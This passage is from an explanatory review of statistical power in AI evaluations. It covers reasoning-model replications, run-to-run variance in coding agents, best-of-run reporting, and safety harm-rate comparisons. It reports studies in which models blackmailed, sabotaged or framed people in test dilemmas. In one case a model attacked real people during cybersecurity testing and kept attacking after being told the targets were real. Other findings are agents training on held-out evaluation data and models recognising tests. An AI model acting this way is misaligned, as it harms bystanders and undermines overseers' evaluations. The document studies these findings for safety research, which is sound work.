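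| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 points | 3.89 points |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 points | 0.36 points |

They also predicted the power of each of the 57 claimed improvements, using the other comparisons to estimate the likely gain and the rate of agreement. Only 46% had predicted power of at least 80%. About 51% of the claimed gains would have been statistically significant, although most of the papers hadn't reported a test. Average predicted power was 70%, but that average describes few of the comparisons well, because a quarter had about 41% or less and another quarter had nearly 100%.

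The regression was fitted to published gains, so it probably overestimated the true gains and therefore the power of the comparisons. Correcting this would lower the power estimates, which strengthens the conclusion that many of the comparisons were underpowered. The same exaggeration would make a new evaluation too small if its sample size were based on published gains. The audit covers old systems, so its 46% figure is not an estimate for current AI papers.

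More recent work shows that small benchmarks still can't separate similar models. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) examines evaluations that save money by using only a small part of a larger benchmark. It measures how far apart two models must be on the full benchmark for the small version to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With 25 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the gap had to be at least 5 points. Among 32 models of similar size, 51% of pairs were closer than that. It often took about 250 questions to rank fairly similar models consistently, and with that many, choosing questions at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods.

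This standard is much weaker than 80% power. A comparison ranks two models correctly 80% of the time if the true gap is 0.84 standard errors, but 80% power at the 5% significance level requires a gap of 2.80 standard errors. Detecting the same gap with that power therefore takes about 11 times as many questions, so 250 is a poor guide to the number needed for a significance test.

Anand's estimates of the smallest detectable differences also need careful interpretation. Seventeen of the published improvements that Anand collected were on MT-Bench. Their median was 0.17 points, and all were below the 0.54-point limit for the benchmark's 80 questions. That limit is the smallest statistically significant difference, so a true gain of that size would have only about 50% power. A gain would need to be about 0.77 points for 80% power. However, Anand's panel of nine judges included a deliberately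 weak one, which added noise and so raised the limit. The limit also applies to Anand's judges and scoring instructions, while the papers used their own.

*How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) introduced sk-power, a free Python library that makes these calculations easier by simulating evaluations and estimating minimum detectable effects. Users still have to decide what size of gain to look for.

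## Whether published capability gains reproduce

Because of low power, some published gains will probably disappear when retested, but only retesting can show which ones. The most thorough check so far covers small language models trained to solve competition mathematics, where many teams reported improvements in early 2025.

### Re-testing mathematical reasoning models

Most of these teams took an existing model and trained it further. Some used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. Others used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model. The teams also tested their models differently. One might average the scores of 64 answers to each question, while another might score a single answer. They also used different temperatures, length limits and marking software.

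In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) first measured how much scores vary when only the random seed for generating answers changes. They ran nine models 20 times each on three tests. The smallest test, AIME'24, consists of the 30 questions from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points.

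They give the standard deviation between runs as 5 to 15 points. The 15 is probably the gap between a model's lowest and highest scores, because random variation in 30 independent answers can't produce a standard deviation above √(0.25 / 30), or 9.1 points. In their later results, with ten runs per model, the standard deviations on AIME'24 are mostly between 3 and 7 points. A single run is still a poor way to compare similar models, because with a standard deviation of 5 points, two runs of the same model differ by more than 5 points about half the time.

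Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested published models using the same hardware and marking software, and the best settings they could find for each model. They ran the small tests ten times and the larger ones three times. The table shows some of the gains over the starting models on AIME'24 and on AIME'25, the following year's 30 questions. The gains have standard errors of about 1 to 3 points as measures of performance on those particular questions.

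| Trained model | Starting model | Gain on AIME'24 | Gain on AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRS (three versions) | DeepSeek R1-Distill 1.5B | 0.2 to 2.6 | −1.0 to 2.4 |
| II-Thought | DeepSeek R1-Distill 1.5B | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| STILL-3 | DeepSeek R1-Distill 1.5B | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| FastCuRL | DeepSeek R1-Distill 1.5B | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek R1-Distill 1.5B | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 10.0 | −0.9 |
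| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5 7B | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| OpenThinker (supervised) | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 18.2 | 18.7 |

OpenRS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues reproduced almost none of that improvement. They also found no significant improvement from STILL-3. Among the reinforcement-learning models built on R1-Distill, they judged that only DeepScaleR improved robustly.

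Other gains held up. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B from 64% to 76–80% on MATH500, a 500-question test, although the developer's instruction-tuned version scored 83%. Supervised fine-tuning produced large gains that mostly carried over to AIME'25.

The paper's findings of no improvement are less secure than its findings of improvement. Its opening chart compares the gains with the spread of single runs of the starting model, but an average of ten runs is about three times as precise as a single run. STILL-3's 6.0-point gain on AIME'24 is 2.6 standard errors from zero, which is significant by an ordinary test for those 30 questions. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, ten runs of each model give 80% power only for gains of at least 6.3 points. A true gain of 3 points would reach significance only about a quarter of the time.

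Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret the weaker results on AIME'25 as overfitting, meaning that training improved performance on familiar problems more than it improved mathematical skill. That may be right, but two sets of 30 questions are weak evidence for it. By Miller's illustrative figures, the choice of 30 questions alone gives each year's gain a standard error of about 5 points, which extra runs can't reduce. Several models show the same pattern, but they all answered the same 60 questions, so their results aren't independent.

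### Averaging more answers

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests. Some developers were already doing more. *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) follows DeepSeek's practice and averages scores over 64 answers per question on AIME. It reports standard errors on AIME'24 of 1.8 points with 16 answers, 1.2 with 32 and 0.7 with 64.

In one paper, reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model from 55.5% to 69.0% on AIME'24 and from 39.0% to 53.6% on AIME'25. The paper's text gives the first gain as 14.5 points, but the scores differ by 13.5. With 64 answers per question, a gain of 13.5 points is more than 13 standard errors from zero. With only one run of each model, the same true gain would have been statistically significant only about 25% to 40% of the time.

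Hochlehnert and colleagues independently measured the same starting model at 52.3% on AIME'24 and 39.0% on AIME'25, so an understated starting score can't explain the gain. A 14-billion-parameter version improved by 8.9 and 17.2 points.

Averaging 16 answers is less adequate for the smaller gains in more recent work. *TGRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 16 answers to compare its reinforcement-learning method with several others. Its 14-billion-parameter model scored 63.4% on AIME'24, against 61.2% for the best of the main competing methods. If the noise is similar to AceReason-Nemotron's, this 2.2-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 2.5 points.

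Because AIME is small, Lin and colleagues repeated the 16-answer evaluation with five seeds. They report that the gaps on AIME were comparable to or larger than the standard deviation between seeds. But the repeat compared their method with GRPO, a standard method that had scored only 57.5%, so it is better evidence of a gain over GRPO than of a gain over the closest competitor.

The number of evaluation runs per test still varies within single papers. In *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran eight evaluations on AIME'24 and the 40-question AMC'23 but one on each of their other tests. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, since answer noise is usually smaller on larger tests, but small gains on the single-run tests remain uncertain.

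Repeated evaluations can also confirm a result. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports as its main finding that replacing about 4% of the starting model's output with the trained model's choices recovers most of the gain from reinforcement learning. The share recovered was 90.5% in the main run, over 120 AIME problems, and 91.7% in a larger run. Six evaluations of one trained model on AIME'25 gave scores from 20.4% to 23.3%, but the finding did not depend on this variation.

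### Training the model again

All of these re-tests used models that the developers had already trained, so they cannot show whether a training method would work a second time. Testing that requires training a model again with the same method.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, calculated how many training runs a convincing comparison needs. If *σ* is the standard deviation between runs and *δ* is the true gain, 80% power at the 5% level requires

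*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*σ*² / *δ*²

runs of each method. This is the same calculation as for the number of questions, with training runs in their place. Verma measured a standard deviation of about 5 points, which gives about 16 runs per method for a 5-point gain, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points.

A caption in Verma's book describes a 5-point gain as already defensible with three runs, but by Verma's own formula, three runs of each method would give only about 23% power.

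The requirement depends heavily on the variation between runs, as the formula shows for other values:

| Standard deviation between training runs | Runs per method for a 5-point gain | For a 3-point gain | For a 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| 3 points | 6 | 16 | 36 |
| 5 points | 16 | 44 | 99 |

The smallest counts are slightly too low, because with only a few runs a team also has to estimate the standard deviation.

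Verma's 5 points is higher than some other measurements, so the 99 runs shouldn't be treated as a general rule. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained one model twice, and the results differed by at most 2.1 points on every benchmark except GPQA, where they differed by 4.0. Verma also found that storing a model's numbers with 4-bit precision cut the standard deviation to about a third, reducing the runs needed for one claim from 56 to about seven.

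Papers from 2026 increasingly repeat the training, usually three to five times. *Residual Advantage* (2026) reports the mean and standard deviation over three training seeds for each method. In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) ran training 58 times to test a way of choosing practice problems. Over five seeds, their preferred selection beat random selection by 2.0 points on GSM8K (school mathematics), 2.9 on Minerva Math and 1.6 on OlympiadBench.

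Those gains are suggestive at best. The preferred method's scores had standard deviations of 1.9 to 3.1 points across seeds, and an ordinary comparison of the averages isn't significant on any of the three benchmarks. Under the team's own statistical model, the overall effect has a 91.3% probability of being positive. A test across individual GSM8K questions gave a p-value of 0.0003, but it treats the trained models as fixed, so it supports a claim about those models much more strongly than a claim about the selection method.

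*Why2Speak* (2026) shows how far those two claims can diverge. The study trained models with two reward schemes, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, using three seeds each. Every trained model showed a statistically significant effect on the study's measure of how behaviour depends on reasoning. But under the accuracy reward, the effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so its direction changed between runs. A paper with only one of those runs could have reported a significant finding that the next run would contradict.

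Three runs also give a poor estimate of how much scores vary between runs. If the three scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to more than six times it. Outside language models, in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of simulated control tasks, the uncertainty interval on two tasks was wider with 20 seeds than with three because the first three runs happened to give similar scores.

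### Run-to-run variation in coding agents

A small difference early in a task can lead a coding agent to take a different approach. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) at two temperatures, running each combination ten times on all 500 tasks. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between single runs, and runs of the same agent often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

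The range overstates the noise in a typical comparison because the gap between the best and worst scores grows with the number of runs. The standard deviations were 0.7 to 1.8 points. Even so, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, comparing one run of each agent would detect a true 2-point gain only about 15% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take nine runs of each agent for a 2-point gain and 36 runs of each for a 1-point gain.

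Other 2026 measurements vary widely:

| Study | Repeated evaluations | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | 10 of each agent | 0.7 to 1.8 points |
| *AgentLens* | 5 of one agent | 0.94 on a 100-point index |
| *SWE-NFI* | 5 of each agent | 0 to 1.4 on its improvement score |
| *EvoWeb* | 3 of each model | 0.004 to about 0.025 in grade |
| *AgentSWE* | 4 or 5 of one agent per benchmark | 4.5 to 20.8, depending on the benchmark |

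An average score can stay stable while individual results change between runs. In *AgentLens* (2026), the overall index barely moved, but 16 of the 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. Consistent scores also don't show that an agent is competent. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), which measures improvements such as faster code, one agent scored 0.0 in all five runs.

*EvoWeb* (2026), a test of building and updating web applications, scored two Anthropic models 0.001 apart and rightly calls the gap noise, since each model's score varied by about 0.025 between runs. *AgentSWE* (2026) evaluated the same starting agent repeatedly and found standard deviations of 14.5 on TerminalBench and 7.8 on OSWorld. With that much variation, a supposedly improved agent could easily score 10 points higher than the starting agent in a single run without being better.

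A developer using an agent on one job faces a related problem, because identical runs can produce different results. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave agents a program that predicts flight delays and asked them to improve it. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each and scored the finished programs on a million flights the agents hadn't seen. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107 on their accuracy measure, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. When two combinations were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

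### Reporting the highest score

Noise is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, but if a developer evaluates a model several times and publishes the best result, the published score will tend to be too high.

Suppose a developer tests one unchanged model ten times on the 198 questions in Miller's example, collecting one answer per question each time. With Miller's answer variance of 1/6, the standard deviation of the score is

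√((1/6) / 198) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 points.

The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 2.9 points, the best of ten runs therefore beats the model's average by about 1.54 × 2.9, or 4.5 points. Someone who runs the model again should expect a score about 4.5 points lower than the developer reported, even though the model really achieved the reported score.

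The effect is larger on smaller tests. With a standard deviation of 5 points, which is typical for AIME'24, the best of ten runs is nearly 8 points above average. That is about as large as DeepScaleR's gain, the biggest that Hochlehnert and colleagues confirmed for a model built on R1-Distill 1.5B. On SWE-bench Verified, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs is about 2.3 points above average.

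Selection also creates false positives. Suppose the developer compares the best of ten runs with a single run of an equally good model, using the usual test for a difference on those questions. The result will be significant in the developer's favour about 14% of the time, instead of the expected 2.5%.

Vu's finding that suppressing null results leaves the replication rate unchanged doesn't apply here, because it assumes that each study produces one unselected estimate. Here the search happens within a study, before there is a result to publish, and it makes comparisons significant that would otherwise have been insignificant. The remedy also differs, since publishing the other nine runs would remove the problem by letting readers use the average.

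Developers can select for a high score without rerunning an identical model. They may try several prompts, or save copies of a model during training and report the best one. Some of the differences between copies are real, but the highest score will still usually be higher than that copy's true accuracy. Verma chose a copy of a search agent that scored 66.7% on one set of trivia questions and 41.7% on another, using about 36 questions from each. On 500 questions from each set, the scores fell to 55.6% and 35.0%.

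Choosing the best attempt is reasonable when the developer wants the finished product rather than a measure of the agent. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that keeping the best of three programs, chosen on one dataset and scored on another, improved the typical result by 0.0081. But they first had to reject programs that broke the task's data rules, for example by training on labelled data meant only for evaluation. Only ten of the 312 runs broke these rules, but they included the seven highest-scoring runs.

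None of these studies establishes how often AI developers publish the best of several runs, so the size of this effect in the literature is unknown.

### Why particular gains failed

The failures have different causes, and a larger sample would have prevented only some of them.

| What happened | Most likely cause | Would more data have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRS's claimed 10 to 15 points largely vanished | Different test settings or an understated baseline | No |
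| Some gains on AIME'24 did not appear on AIME'25 | Familiar questions, or chance in which questions appeared | Yes, if they were new questions |
| The effect in *Why2Speak* changed direction | Variation between training runs | Yes, if they were new training runs |
| Verma's search agent lost 7 to 11 points | Choosing the best copy on a small test | Yes |
| A 16.7-point gain in Verma's work became a 23.6-point loss | A change in how the model generated answers | No |

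Random noise probably doesn't explain the OpenRS result. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the original AIME'24 score as an average over 32 answers per question, which would reduce a standard deviation of 5 points to about 0.9. Even the best of ten such averages would be only about 1.4 points too high.

Test settings can produce score differences as large as published gains. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied only the temperature, scores moved by up to 15 points. The same OpenRS model's AIME'24 score differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters. One model scored 22.2% under one marking framework and 17.7% under another, but that comparison used only three seeds, so part of the gap may be noise.

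Poorly chosen settings distort measured gains most when they affect only the starting model. If a team underestimates its baseline by 5 points, every method it tests will seem 5 points better than it is. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Chandak and colleagues couldn't confirm the gains in seven papers that claimed reinforcement learning had improved reasoning, because the papers gave the starting models much lower scores than other sources had reported. Another team found understated baselines in 60 of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve a class of physics equations faster than conventional methods.

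Test questions in the training data are harder to rule out. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists this contamination and the quality of the starting model among the factors that confuse the debate over what reinforcement learning achieves. *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a result from Shao and colleagues, who found that even random rewards greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math models, but not Llama or OLMo models. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the training must have drawn out something the Qwen models already had, which could be mathematical skill, memorised problems or both. Cheng and colleagues found that scores on 2024 competition problems fell by 14 points when the numbers and wording changed, which suggests that familiarity matters for at least some models.

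Low power in the original evaluations probably contributed to many of the smaller claims, especially those from one run on 30 questions. The number is hard to estimate because a re-test that failed to reproduce a small gain may also have lacked power.

None of the failures in the table occurred because someone used an inflated estimate to decide how large a replication should be. Hochlehnert and colleagues chose ten runs because averages were fairly stable by the tenth, not because a published gain implied that ten would be enough. The competitions had already fixed the number of questions.

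Basing the number of runs on an overestimated gain could become more common as researchers adopt power calculations. Suppose a paper reports a 12-point gain on AIME'24 when the true gain is 6 points, and the standard deviation between runs is 5 points. A team that planned for 90% power using the reported gain would run each model four times and have only about 40% power. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend choosing enough runs to detect the "expected" effect, which is safe only if the expectation doesn't come from a noisy result. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that detecting a difference between their agents would take 39 to 113 runs of each, but they base this on observed differences that were only about two to three standard errors from zero. A repeat of that size could easily be too small.

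### Very large gains

Sampling noise can't plausibly explain the largest improvements. Open Reasoner Zero's gain of 16 points on AIME'24 was more than ten standard errors from zero for those questions. AceReason-Nemotron's 7-billion-parameter model gained about 14 points on both years' tests, well beyond what chance would produce even with a standard error of about 4 points from the choice of 60 questions. When a model goes from solving almost none of a benchmark to solving most of it, no power calculation is needed to show that it has improved on that benchmark.

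A gain can be far larger than the noise and still fail to reproduce when the model is run differently. Verma's 16.7-point improvement appeared when the model always chose its most likely next word. It became a 23.6-point loss, averaged over four seeds, when the model could reason at length before answering. Testing on more questions would have made both results more precise, but it would not have shown which one described the model's ability.

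## Claims that one model is safer than another

A claim that a new model is safer than an old one usually rests on a comparison of their harm rates in a test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, and that such rates are typically given without confidence intervals. When the rates are low, the comparison can depend on a handful of harmful answers.

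### Why low harm rates take more prompts to compare

Suppose a team tests each model on *n* separate prompts, and the true harm rates are *p*₁ for the old model and *p*₂ for the new one. For 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each model needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

prompts. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, this gives

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0099 + 0.004975) / 0.005² ≈ 4,670.

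The table applies the formula to other cases in which the new model halves the harm rate.

| True fall in harm rate | Prompts per model | Expected harmful answers, old and new model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 25% | 55 | 28 and 14 |
| 10% to 5% | 432 | 43 and 22 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,670 | 47 and 23 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 47,000 | 47 and 24 |

Safety comparisons need large samples because small differences in harm rates matter, not because low rates are noisier than high ones. Few people care about half a point of accuracy, but a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% removes half the harm. Detecting a half-point difference between two accuracies near 50% would take about 157,000 questions, far more than detecting the same difference between two low harm rates. When both harm rates are ten times lower, the variance is about ten times smaller but the squared difference is 100 times smaller, so the comparison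 needs ten times as many prompts. For rare harms, statistical power depends on the number of harmful answers, and detecting a halving takes about 47 from the old model.

### An audit of eight test suites

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) estimates the power of eight safety test suites to detect that a new model's harm rate is half the old model's. Power ranges from 14.9% to 59.3% if the old model's rate is 1%, and half of the suites have adequate power if it is 8%. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company that could benefit if developers came to distrust public test suites, so the arithmetic is worth checking.

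The formula above reproduces Kaur's requirement of 4,670 prompts per model, or 3,679 for a one-sided test. A one-sided test can detect only a fall in harm and has a lower threshold for significance. Kaur's power figures match a one-sided test, while the last column of the table gives approximate power for the two-sided test more common in research.

| Suite | Prompts | Power in Kaur's simulation | Power with a two-sided test |
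|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 13% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 15% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 47% |

The choice of test also determines whether AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough to detect a fall from 8% to 4%. A one-sided test requires about 433 prompts per model, and a two-sided test requires about 550.

At the two ends of Kaur's range are XSTest, whose 250 prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Neither measures harmful answers. Kaur acknowledges this, and that the audit assumes the harm rates instead of measuring them. The audit therefore shows what a suite of a given size could detect at a given harm rate, but doesn't show that any published comparison was wrong.

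Low power can also hide a decline in safety. If a new model's harm rate doubled from 0.5% to 1%, a two-sided test on 520 prompts per model would miss the increase about 85% of the time. The developer could then truthfully report no significant difference in safety.

### Giving both models the same prompts

Kaur's calculation treats the two models' results as independent samples, but evaluators usually give both models the same prompts. A paired analysis can then require fewer prompts, especially if each model answers each prompt several times. How many fewer depends on which prompts each model fails on. The table shows this for a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, with 80% power and a two-sided test.

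| Assumption about the prompts | Answers per prompt | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each model gets separate prompts | 1 | 4,670 |
| Half of the new model's failures are on prompts where the old one also fails | 1 | 3,130 |
| All of the new model's failures are on prompts where the old one also fails | 1 | 1,560 |
| On 5% of prompts, the old model fails 20% of the time and the new one 10%; neither fails on the rest | 1 | 4,070 |
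| The same | 10 | 540 |

In the last case, AdvBench's 520 prompts would give about 78% power instead of 15%. So the objection to Kaur's figures is strong if models fail only some of the time on risky prompts. A disclosure that Kaur discusses suggests that they do. Anthropic sampled five answers from its Claude 2 model to each of 328 harmful prompts and flagged four of the prompts. On one of those four, the model failed in about half of its answers.

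Sampling repeated answers reduces the number of prompts needed, but not the computation. In the example, 540 prompts with ten answers each require 5,400 answers per model, more than the 4,670 in the unpaired comparison. This may still be worthwhile because an evaluator can generate answers automatically but may struggle to write thousands of distinct prompts. If each prompt either always or never produces a harmful answer, repeated answers add no information.

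Many test suites contain variations on a limited number of templates, and this overlap increases the number of prompts required. By the formula Kaur uses, groups of ten prompts with a correlation of 0.1 between their results would raise the unpaired requirement by a factor of 1.9, to nearly 8,900. Pairing would remove some of the extra noise.

### Planning a repeat around a measured fall in harm

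Suppose a developer tests two models on 400 prompts each and finds ten harmful answers from the old model and two from the new one. The harm rate has apparently fallen from 2.5% to 0.5%, and the result is significant. A second team wants to confirm it with 90% power and follows the common power rule, planning as if the measured fall were the true one. For separate samples, it calculates

*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (0.024375 + 0.004975) / 0.02² ≈ 771

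prompts per model.

If the true rates are 1.5% and 0.75%, the new model halves the harm, but the fall is 0.75 points, not 2. With 771 prompts per model, the standard error of the difference is about 0.54 points, so the fall is 1.4 standard errors from zero. Realised power is about 29%, and reaching 90% would take about 4,150 prompts per model.

The first comparison had about 17% power. When a study with so little power reaches significance, it exaggerates the effect by a factor of about 2.5 on average, so an estimate 2.7 times too large is not unusual.

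With so few harmful answers, the plan is also very sensitive to chance. If the new model had given three harmful answers instead of two, the second team would have planned for about 1,090 prompts, and if it had given one, about 560. All of these samples are much smaller than 4,150.

The repeat would fail about 71% of the time, and the developer might then abandon a training method that halves harmful answers. That mistake would result from using too few prompts, and a larger repeat would correct it. But if the new model were safer only on the kind of prompt tested, adding more prompts of that kind would not reveal this.

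### A gain that repeats but doesn't carry over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) separates these two problems unusually well. The team, mostly at Anthropic, wanted to stop models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where they had an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such opportunities 22% of the time.

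The team first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI system behaving well in similar dilemmas, which lowered the rate only to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%.

The number of test runs needed to establish these improvements differs greatly. The table assumes independent runs, 80% power and a two-sided test.

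| Comparison | Misbehaviour rate | Runs needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and first training set | 22% to 15% | 480 |
| Original model and examples with reasons | 22% to 3% | 44 |
| Smaller and larger sets of examples with reasons | 3% to 1% | 770 |

Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain the fall from 22% to 3%, even with a fairly small number of runs. These figures don't account for variation between training runs. But the team repeated some of the measurements with training sets of equal size and got similar results, which makes it less likely that the fall came from one lucky training run.

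The team also used an automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour to check whether the improvement extended to other situations. Training on dilemmas similar to the test did not improve the audit results, although anyone who reran the original dilemmas would probably have found the low rate again. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

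Training did carry over when the examples showed the model advising a user who faced an ethical problem, instead of facing one itself. This training used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of dilemmas and reduced misbehaviour on the original test to about the same level. It also gave the best overall result on the audit.

The audit detected an improvement from the advice training, which makes its earlier finding of no improvement more credible. On its own, that earlier finding could mean that the audit was too small or too insensitive to detect an improvement. The second result shows that the audit wasn't completely insensitive, though it could still have missed a smaller benefit. The audit also covers a finite set of situations. Kutasov and colleagues say that they can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere and that other laboratories should try to replicate their results.

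### Replaying a security incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model took harmful actions against real people uninvolved in the test. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate could be from about 11% to 35%.

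Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the most serious run in a simulation without internet access. Each replay began with a summary of the model's earlier work. The team added between zero and 16 clarifications to the summary, indicating for example that the people the model was targeting were real and not part of the test. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels. The clarifications did not lower the attack rate, and with all 16 in place Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. (The team counted preparing an attack as continuing it.)

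Comparing two groups of 25 replays can reliably detect only a large drop in the attack rate. If the model attacked in every replay without clarifications, the difference would be significant in Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, only if at least six of the 25 replays with clarifications ended without an attack. For an 80% chance of that result, the true attack rate with clarifications would have to be about 70%, so the minimum detectable effect is about 30 percentage points. If the true rate were 85%, the difference would be significant only about 16% of the time.

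The result is more informative than that figure suggests. All 25 replays with 16 clarifications ended in an attack, so the true attack rate under those conditions is at least 89% with 95% confidence. The clarifications could have lowered the rate slightly, but a fall to 70% is very unlikely. After a study, the confidence interval is a better guide to which effects remain possible than the minimum detectable effect.

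When explicitly instructed not to attack, the model attacked in only three of 25 replays, or 12%. Chance can't plausibly explain such a large drop, but the remaining rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 31%. Someone deciding whether an explicit prohibition is a sufficient safeguard would need a much more precise figure.

All of these replays started from the same incident, so they are closest to rerunning the same question. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios to find out whether the behaviour occurred elsewhere, running each scenario two to five times per model.

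| Model | Runs | Runs in which the model attempted the final step of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The gap between Mythos 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.1, is far too large to be noise. The order of the safest models is much less certain. Opus 5 made about five attempts in 500 runs and Opus 5.5 made none in 300, but this difference is not significant even if every run is independent, and runs of the same scenario probably aren't. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because 153 of its 200 runs reached the limit on text length before the evaluation was due to end.

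Even the large gap doesn't prove that Mythos 5.1 would behave better outside a test. The newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. Running another 10,000 scenarios that the models could recognise wouldn't solve this problem.

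The replays also showed that models that answer questions safely don't always act safely. With several clarifications in place, Mythos 5 usually said when asked directly that continuing would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. Five of the other six models in this comparison often did the same. When the question was whether the targeted person was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in only three models. A safety test made up of direct questions could give the same reassuring score every time and still poorly predict what the model does during a long task.

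### When the grader is wrong

Safety evaluations can produce thousands of answers, so researchers often use another language model to grade them. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight such graders the same 900 answers and the same marking instructions. The graders marked between 1.0% and 24.8% of the answers as complying with a harmful request. Human annotators marked about 27% of a sample of about 100 answers as complying.

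The lowest figure came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that researchers can run on their own computers. It found no harmful compliance in 900 answers from a second model, while other graders found up to 19.9%. It marked most of the harmful answers as evasive. It still agreed with Bin Safi's reference grader on 78% of the 900 answers, because most were clear refusals that almost any grader could recognise.

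Grading 100 times as many answers would shrink the standard error of the 1.0% figure from about 0.3 percentage points to 0.03, but the figure would still estimate the wrong number.

If a grader missed the same share of harmful answers from both models, a comparison could still identify the safer one, but it would need a much larger sample. For example, suppose one model gave harmful answers to 10% of prompts and the other to 5%. If the grader caught only one harmful answer in 25, the measured rates would be 0.4% and 0.2%. Detecting that difference would take about 11,700 prompts per model instead of 432.

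However, a grader may miss a larger share of harmful answers from one model than from another. Of the answers that the reference grader marked as harmful, Llama-3.1-8B also marked as harmful 8 of 152 from one model and none of 128 from the other. A model can therefore appear safer because its harmful answers are harder for the grader to recognise, and repeating the evaluation with the same grader would tend to give the same wrong result. Bin Safi recommends publishing how many answers a grader put in each category. A grader that has marked hundreds of answers as evasive and none as harmful needs checking by hand before anyone relies on its harm rate.

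## Claims that a dangerous capability is absent

Before releasing a model, a developer may want to show that it can't break into a protected network, or that it gives novices no real help with making a biological weapon. The evidence is usually a null result, meaning that the model failed every attempt or that people who used it did no better than people who didn't. Low power makes null results more likely, so a study that is too small tends to support the developer's claim.

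### Testing against a threshold

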